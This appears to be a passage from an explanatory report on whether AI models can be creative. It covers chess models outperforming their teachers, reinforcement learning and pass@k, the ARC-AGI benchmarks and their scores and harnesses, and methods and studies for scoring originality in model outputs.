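But the comparison favours the Picbreeder network. Its users repeatedly chose parents whose offspring looked interesting, which in effect selected networks that varied well. The trained network only had to copy one picture, so nothing in its training encouraged reuse. A language model has to fit trillions of tokens with a limited number of weights, which makes it useful to apply one method to many cases.

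Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests it used different methods for the same sum. They acknowledge that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models. They think the disorder may remain inside these models, but that claim needs its own test, such as whether models with equal scores differ in how easily they learn something new.

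### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A predictor can do better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next move in games from the chess website Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The models were not given the rules or shown the board.

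The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities as they are, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

Suppose weak players find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of six mistakes, each 10 percent of the time. A perfect predictor of these players gives the best move a probability of 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, it plays as badly as they do. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the best move, although none of the players does. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions, probably because weak players often play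 reasonably well until they make one serious blunder.

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if people make different ones. If everyone makes the same mistake, the vote preserves it, as a vote among astronomers before Copernicus would have kept the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the players' moves.

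Zhang and colleagues show that a model can outperform all its teachers just by removing their errors. They say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A superhuman score on a benchmark with known answers is therefore weak evidence of creativity.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results instead of for matching a text, so it could in principle teach the model something that isn't in its training data. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), questioned whether it does. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and let each model try every problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

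An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. A base model solves each of six problems in 20 percent of attempts and each of four others in 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves each of the first six in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 54% |
| 100 | 85% | 60% |
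| 1,000 | 100% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt or a few, but the base models solved more when given many. The trained models used methods that the base models already produced some of the time. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new abilities.

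If this holds generally, a benchmark score could rise while a model's creative range shrinks. In the table, a benchmark that counted only first answers would show a large improvement, although the model had lost its chance of solving the four hardest problems.

A model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck, which is one reason to doubt pass@k. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. A proof or a working program is harder to get right by accident, so results on those tasks are more informative.

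The fact that a base model could have produced an answer also doesn't show that it already had the ability to solve the problem. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became far stronger than earlier champion programs. Its random starting version could have played any of its later games, but with about 30 legal moves at each turn, it would have played a given sequence of 40 moves on average about once in $10^{59}$ tries. Reinforcement learning only changed the probabilities, yet it would be odd to say that AlphaZero learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues show more than that the answers were possible, because their base models found them in a number of attempts that people could run.

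AlphaZero's example suggests that the result depends on how developers train a model. A model can't learn from a problem it never solves, because it never gets a reward for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies to Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which generally means moving from easier problems to harder ones. Suppose a problem takes two skills, and the base model gets each right once in a thousand tries. It will solve the problem about once in a million tries, so it will almost never get a reward. If it first practises each skill on easier problems until it succeeds half the time, it will solve the full problem about once in four tries.

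Reinforcement learning often seems to just make existing abilities more reliable, but nothing about the method seems to limit it to this. Yue and colleagues' results come from particular training runs in 2025 and don't set a limit for the systems of 2026. Greater reliability alone can also matter for discovery. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an insight, raising that chance to one in a thousand makes the insight practical to find, even though the model could already have written it.

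### What search and checking add

Most of the evidence that predictors can't produce something new concerns a model that answers once. A larger system can generate many candidates with the model, discard the failures and build on the rest. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each try, it has a 63 percent chance of finding it in 1,000 independent tries. Its prediction loss is the same whether it gets one try or 1,000, so loss doesn't measure how much the whole system will discover.

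Checking helps most when a system can check each step separately. Suppose a solution needs three insights, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try. A system that can check only the finished solution needs about a billion tries, while one that can confirm each insight before looking for the next needs about 3,000.

A checker also removes some of the pressure towards accepted opinion, since an experiment can support a theory that every textbook rejects. But the model must still assign the unpopular idea enough probability for it to appear among the candidates, so the search has to generate more candidates when the base model strongly favours the consensus.

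Search does much less to answer Deutsch's and Wolf's point about choosing problems. A model can easily list a thousand research questions, but no program can check which are worth years of work. Human experts can judge that, but only slowly.

Wolf suggests testing this with a recent discovery that a model doesn't know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits this is difficult because most models train on nearly everything people have written. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before a discovery, such as physics up to 1904, and see whether it questioned the assumptions that Einstein dropped the following year. They would have far less training text, so a failure might only mean the model was too weak. A success would be strong evidence that a system trained to predict can ask a new question, provided the researchers hadn't given it hints.

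## Do tests made of unfamiliar puzzles capture creative problem-solving?

Unfamiliar puzzles test part of creative problem-solving, because the solver has to work out a rule it hasn't met before. They don't test whether the solver can find a problem worth solving or tell a good idea from a worthless one. The best-known puzzles of this kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet started in 2019. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 90 percent on the second and third versions and had nearly saturated the first.

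### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they had to learn the game using abilities that also work for other things. But a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers and be unable to learn anything else.

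Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places.

For each task, his formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by the difficulty of generalizing from practice to the test, then divides by the system's prior knowledge plus its relevant practice. It then averages the results over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. By this measure, the first is more intelligent. A program with a winning strategy built in would get little credit, and so would one that had practised on the hands used in the test.

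Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. Legg and Hutter's formula can't be computed exactly either. Unlike them, Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale of intelligence. People find their way easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised too, and that tests should cover the range of tasks that matter to people.

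A fair test also has to assume the same starting knowledge for everyone. Chollet chose what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and space that people seem to be born with. He excluded language and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

### Solving one puzzle

Chollet's first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, then a test input. The solver must produce the whole output grid for the test input, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong. The small invented puzzle below works the same way. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow, and the dots are empty squares.

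```
             Input          Output
Example 1    R R . . .      B B . . .
             R . . . B      B . . . .
             . . . . .      . . . . .
```

Example 2    G . . . .      . . . . .
             . . . B B      . . . G G
             . . . . B      . . . . G

Test         R . . . .      ?
             R . . Y Y
             . . . Y Y
```

The solver first has to see shapes instead of 15 separate squares. In the first example, the red shape turns blue and the blue square disappears. At least four rules would explain this:

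- Red always becomes blue.
- The shape on the left takes the colour of the one on the right.
- The upper shape takes the colour of the lower one.
- The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one.

In the second example, a blue shape on the right and lower down turns green, so only the size rule of the four still works. In the test grid, the yellow shape is larger, so it turns red and the red bar disappears. The solver has to apply the rule to a colour that wasn't in the examples, and to a smaller shape that now has two squares instead of one.

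Finding a puzzle's rule can be creative in Boden's personal sense, since the rule may be new to the solver, but not in her historical sense, because the puzzle's designer thought of it first.

### Why ARC changed

Progress on the first version was slow until late 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20 percent, and the best score was still about 34 percent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold over that period. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its reasoning model o3 had scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with about 172 times as much computation.

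ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but made the puzzles harder to solve with sheer computing power. The puzzles test what Chollet calls compositional generalization, which involves combining rules. For example, a designer could add a frame to the puzzle above and have the frame's colour determine whether the larger or the smaller shape changes. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task.

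ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with games. One reason, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that even a carefully made fixed dataset loses its value once developers train on data aimed at it. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player has to discover by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Existing video games wouldn't work as well. For example, models had already been trained on text about Pokémon, according to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize.

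The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level in that many actions or fewer.

### Scores up to December 2026

The table shows how scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro are from a list IntuitionLabs compiled, and Jeremy Berman's result is from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

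| Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 3% | – |
| September 2025 | Berman's search, using a language model | 29.4% | $3,648 in total |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using GPT-5.2 | 75% (public tasks) | under $8 per task |
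| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry | 91.25% | – |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading commercial models. Poetiq's score, reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), is for published tasks, while Chen's is for hidden ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in this year's competition. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on a separate leaderboard.

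Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. The best models scored below 1 percent at its launch in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol led with 7.78 percent in July. Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also lets it keep its earlier reasoning, using features the model's developer built for long tasks.

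| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the others. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. Turning off its reasoning raised the cost of the standard run to almost $50,000 and lowered the score to 35.2 percent. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

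GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's own argument gives a reason to doubt high scores, since developers can train a model to be skilled at ARC, as they can with chess. Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of puzzles in the same style. ARC Prize found a sign of such training in 2025. Models receive the grids as numbers, and one model's reasoning used the right colour for each number although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours.

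In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.78 percent on the unpublished ones, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The gap is a reason to trust results on unpublished games more, although the public games may simply be easier.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than ARC assumes shouldn't take the test, because comparing them with people would be unfair. That seems to rule out every model trained on trillions of tokens. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids the problem by measuring how much experience a player needs within the game. But it can't correct for what the player knew beforehand, which also gives an advantage to adults who have played video games for years.

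### Large search budgets

A system can also solve ARC puzzles by trying many rules. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. His system scored 43 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $40,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

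Creative work can involve search, but search is unusually easy in ARC because a computer can use the examples to reject most wrong rules immediately.

ARC-AGI-3 discourages trial and error by counting actions. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the time limits in an early version of the contest allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, and the number of actions only broke ties. Under the present scoring, a player that needs thousands of attempts does badly.

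The scoring doesn't limit how much a model thinks between actions, though. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. A model can then make most of its mistakes in its own copy of the game, where they don't count toward its score. This is like working out an experiment on paper first, and it is a real gain by Chollet's definition because the model learns more from each action.

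### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can also get the right answer by using a rule the designer didn't intend. In the invented puzzle, the larger shape is also the wider one in both examples and in the test. A solver that never counted squares could follow the rule "the wider shape takes the narrower one's colour" and get full marks. A grid with a column of three squares beside a row of two would distinguish this rule from the intended one, because the column is larger but the row is wider.

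*PotARCin* (2026) addresses this problem by testing whether a solver can reuse the rule from an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in closely related tasks, rather than by making the puzzles harder. This is a better test of whether the solver found the intended rule.

### Who deserves the credit for a high score

The same model can score very differently with different harnesses, the software built around it, so it is unclear how much of a score belongs to the model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games from 30 to 100 percent by building an agent system around it. Particle News reports that a harness from Duke University raised a Claude model's score on one game from 0.25 to 97.1 percent. If engineers study a game and build the right strategy into the harness, they have done some of the problem-solving themselves.

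OpenAI argued that this doesn't explain its own gains. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The two settings let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Neither contains any strategy for the games, so it is reasonable to credit the model with the improvement.

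ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It kept the standard harness because that harness treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under those conditions too. The adapter score is probably a better guide to what a model can do in practice, since people who use a model for research can let it keep its reasoning.

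GPT-5.6 Sol's case also shows that a low score doesn't rule out original work. A mathematician choosing an assistant from the July leaderboard might have rejected a model that had just solved a famous problem.

### Chollet and his critics

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Early results on ARC-AGI-3 support this criticism. The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated by March 2026, yet the same generation of models scored below 1 percent on the new games. Skill at grid puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games, although the harness may account for part of the difference in scores.

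The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. Chollet had already partly conceded this, writing that many definitions could be valid and that he wanted one researchers could use to measure progress.

Semafor reports that he said in 2026 that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. When the improvement came within six months, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but didn't claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, though it can look like moving the goalposts. ARC Prize designs each version to find something that people can still do and AI can't.

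### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. ARC Prize also says it is studying how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

The existing games may already prompt some invention. GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a maze game with guards, where a harness let it run code, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. These could be creative solutions, but the score reflects only how many actions they save.

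ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the grid puzzles to testing whether a model can choose a problem, because the player has to work out what the goal is. But the designer has already set the goal, the game moves to the next level when the player reaches it, and the player never has to judge whether it is worth reaching. A researcher choosing what to study has no hidden goal to find and no signal that the choice was right.

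If ARC-AGI-4's designers already know the answer to a task, a model that finds it has only rediscovered it. One alternative is to set tasks that have no known best answer but that a computer can score, such as writing a faster program for scheduling trains, and to put no upper limit on the score. A model could then surprise the designers with its solution, although they would still have chosen the problem.

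## Can originality itself be scored?

Researchers can score parts of originality, but each method can give unoriginal work a high score. Across AI models, ratings of creative writing rise with general capability scores, but the variety of a model's answers does not, and on some measures it falls.

### Creativity tests designed for people

The simplest way to score originality is to give models the creativity tests that psychologists designed for people, such as listing unusual uses for an object. But many good answers are already on the web, so a model can score well by recalling them.

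A test can also measure something different in models from what it measures in people. In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker sees three words, such as "cream", "skate" and "water", and has to find one word that goes with all of them ("ice"). The score is the share of correct answers. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave this test and others to 55 models and compared the results with benchmarks of creative work. Models that scored higher on the Remote Associates Test also tended to score higher on creative writing, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.62 on three writing benchmarks. The researchers then removed the part of the writing scores that they could predict from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The remaining correlations were between 0.08 and 0.28, and none was clearly different from zero, so in models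 the test seems to measure mostly general ability.

### Distance between word meanings

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the answer using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for closely related words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For $n$ words, the score is

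$$\frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1-\cos(w_i, w_j)\big),$$

which is 100 times the average distance between pairs. Suppose someone names only "cat", "dog" and "justice", and the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and justice, and 0.15 for dog and justice. The distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.85, so the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "volcano" would raise it.

People average 78.4 on this test and models average 81.1. But a short program that chooses words by the distances between them, and can do nothing else, scored 94.1 when Schapiro's team tried it. A model with a high score may have learned a similar procedure or memorised a good list.

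A test that is easy to cheat on can still be informative as long as nobody has a reason to cheat. This test was the best predictor of creative writing in the study, and its correlations with the three writing benchmarks ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. They ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 after the correction for MMLU-Pro.

### Overlap with existing text

Another way to score originality is to check how much of a text already exists. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched the Pile, a very large collection of text from 2020, for each four-word sequence in a text. The novelty score is the share of sequences that the Pile doesn't contain. "The moon is a retired lighthouse" has three four-word sequences: "the moon is a", "moon is a retired" and "is a retired lighthouse". If the Pile contains only the first, the novelty score is 67 percent.

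This measures new wording, not new ideas. The scrambled sentence "Lighthouse moon a retired the is" would probably score 100 percent, and an old joke retold in odd words would also score well. Wang and colleagues therefore define creativity as novelty multiplied by quality, so a scrambled sentence scores zero.

Somebody still has to score quality, and methods that raise novelty often lower it. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of making small models more creative. Min-p sampling stops a model from choosing tokens that are far less probable than the most probable one. The method from *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model directly for creativity. The table gives average results on a scale from 0 to 1.

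| Method | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.506 | 0.447 |
| Min-p sampling | 0.565 | 0.374 |
| Doubling the temperature | 0.222 | 0.610 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 0.097 | 0.560 |

Multiplying the two averages gives a rough combined score. The unmodified model scores highest of the four, at 0.23, and doubling the temperature lowers the score to 0.14. Another model judged the quality of the writing. The models tested had only 7 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones might manage the trade-off better.

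### One original answer and a thousand copies

Scoring answers one at a time can't show whether a model keeps repeating the same idea. Suppose only one person in a hundred would compare time to a pickpocket. A judge who reads that comparison in a model's answer may reasonably call it original. If the model gives the same comparison to 1,000 users, 1,000 judges who each see one answer could all give it the same high mark. The model's average would then be no lower than that of a model that gave 1,000 different, equally good comparisons.

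In Schapiro's study, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task even though it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its answers.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured variety in *NoveltyBench* by asking 20 models each of 1,100 questions ten times. Each question, such as "Tell me a riddle," has many good answers. A separate program sorted each set of ten answers into groups. Two answers belong to different groups if someone who had seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so a story with new character names but the same plot doesn't count as different. The first score is the number of groups.

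The second score, utility, also includes quality. A repeated answer is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality mark out of 10. Later answers count for less, because a user may stop asking. With an 80 percent chance that the user asks for another answer each time, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Suppose a model gives three answers. The first is worth 8, the second repeats it, and the third is new and worth 6. The utility is

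$$\frac{1 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0.64 \times 6}{1 + 0.8 + 0.64} = 4.9.$$

If the second answer had been new and also worth 8, the utility would have been 7.5.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
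| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Within a model family, larger models often gave less varied answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times when asked for the best car of 2023. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. As a group, the eight gave more varied answers than most of the models, although they all worked or studied at one university.

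Counting different answers is misleading when the answers are bad. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had one of the lower utility scores. Variety also isn't always desirable. Any one of the eight researchers would probably have recommended the same car if asked again, and a user who wants reliable advice may prefer a model that also repeats its recommendation.

A model whose answers lack variety may still be able to produce different ones. When Zhang's team kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the human group. The test stopped at eight answers, though, and a model may run out of new ones later.

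### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often share favourite answers, so people who use different models may still see similar ideas. They asked 25 models 100 open questions, 50 times each, and compared the answers using embeddings of whole texts. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's models, when asked for a motto for a self-help page, produced the same nine words.

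The researchers' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They mapped the answers in two dimensions and saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang's data were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the original comparison implied.

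Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, by having a model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the 2,150 answers they obtained from Jiang's team, and a weaver or something similar in 3.3 percent. A river also appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, rather than two main ideas.

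Nobody knows how this compares with people, who have described time as a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They did find that asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

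### What post-training does to originality

Post-training probably causes some of this sameness. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions chose 7 far too often, while the base model chose more evenly. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that used their move probabilities to pick the best reply. The large base model won 34 percent of rounds and lost 49 percent. Meta's own post-trained version won 17 percent and lost 67 percent because it was easier to predict.

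The base model and two post-trained versions then each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, 720 times in all, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic. The post-trained versions wrote the most pleasant poem on every topic and the preferred one on three of the four.

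Preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality. Developers often use people's preferences in post-training, so they may be training models to write pleasantly at the expense of originality. Four topics and one base model are too few to establish this for models in general.

Schapiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in five pairs of models. Post-training raised the average score on the Divergent Association Task from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. Someone who scored only individual answers would conclude that post-training had made the models more creative.

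### Ratings by other models

Formulas can't measure whether a story is moving or a research idea is sensible, so many evaluators use another model to rate the work. The largest study of this kind is *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which combines 67 text datasets covering brainstorming, problem solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. Each dataset keeps its original scoring method, and 24 of the 67 use model judges.

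Some judges score more generously than others, which makes the models they happen to rate look better. Beaty and colleagues used three judges from different companies, had two of them rate each answer, and estimated how strict each judge was to correct for this. The correction can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If all three like polished prose, for instance, it will treat their agreement as evidence of quality.

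Model judges are also less reliable when answers are of similar quality or when people disagree about them. Jiang's team had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and models' ratings followed the human average less closely in both cases. An unusual idea is likely to divide opinion, so this is a serious weakness in a test of originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing scientific papers focus too much on technical correctness and too little on novelty.

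### Expert ratings of research ideas

Experts can recognise an idea that their field has already tried, but their first impressions can be wrong. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from people and from AI for research on how to prompt language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the wording wouldn't reveal which ideas were the AI's. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing who had written them. In 298 reviews, they rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

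The AI system wrote 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 5 percent, or 200, remained after a program removed near-duplicates, even though the instructions had included the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. Asking for something different may therefore work for eight answers but not for thousands.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the main method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

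| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI's lead disappeared. Effectiveness scores could fall because a method didn't work. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, since the main method hadn't changed. Reviewers may see more easily from a full paper that a method resembles earlier work, or they may be less willing to call a method novel once they know it failed.

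After the experiments, human ideas had higher average scores on every measure, but with only 43 ideas the differences could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts' first ratings favoured the AI's ideas too much. Scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly, even among ideas from the same source. The AI system was built on a model from June 2024, so the study doesn't show how good current models' ideas are.

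### Do originality scores rise with general capability?

Whether originality can be scored depends on the kind of originality. Schapiro and colleagues calculated how closely models' results on seven creativity benchmarks followed their MMLU-Pro scores.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Writing, by users' votes | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Writing, by a model judge | 0.77 |
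| Kombine | New combinations of unrelated things | 0.61 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Stories with required elements, by model judges | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas, by model judges | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of repeated answers | −0.32 |
| Artificial Hivemind | Variety of repeated answers | −0.59 |

Some of these comparisons cover few models. With 20 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the figures for LiveIdeaBench and NoveltyBench may reflect no relationship. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by the small number of models.

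The high correlation for Arena Creative Writing is weaker evidence about originality than it seems. Users vote for the answer they prefer, and in West and Potts's contests, people's preferences were almost unrelated to originality. Wang and colleagues also found that the creative-writing ranking closely follows the site's overall ranking. Voters may mostly be rewarding clear writing that follows the prompt.

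*AGC-Bench* is a broader test of 83 models. A single factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance across its six areas of creativity, so a model that was good at one was usually good at the others. The overall creativity score correlated at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro among the 57 models that had both scores, and at 0.55 with a reasoning test that uses analogies between strings of letters in shuffled alphabets.

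Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to general ability but separable from it. However, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between ordinary benchmarks in different categories, such as programming and mathematics, so creativity is only slightly more separate from general knowledge than these categories are from each other. Creativity and general knowledge are also much more closely related in models than intelligence and divergent thinking are in people. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher MMLU-Pro score will also have the higher creativity score in about 71 percent of pairs. The equivalent figure for intelligence and divergent thinking in people is 58 percent.

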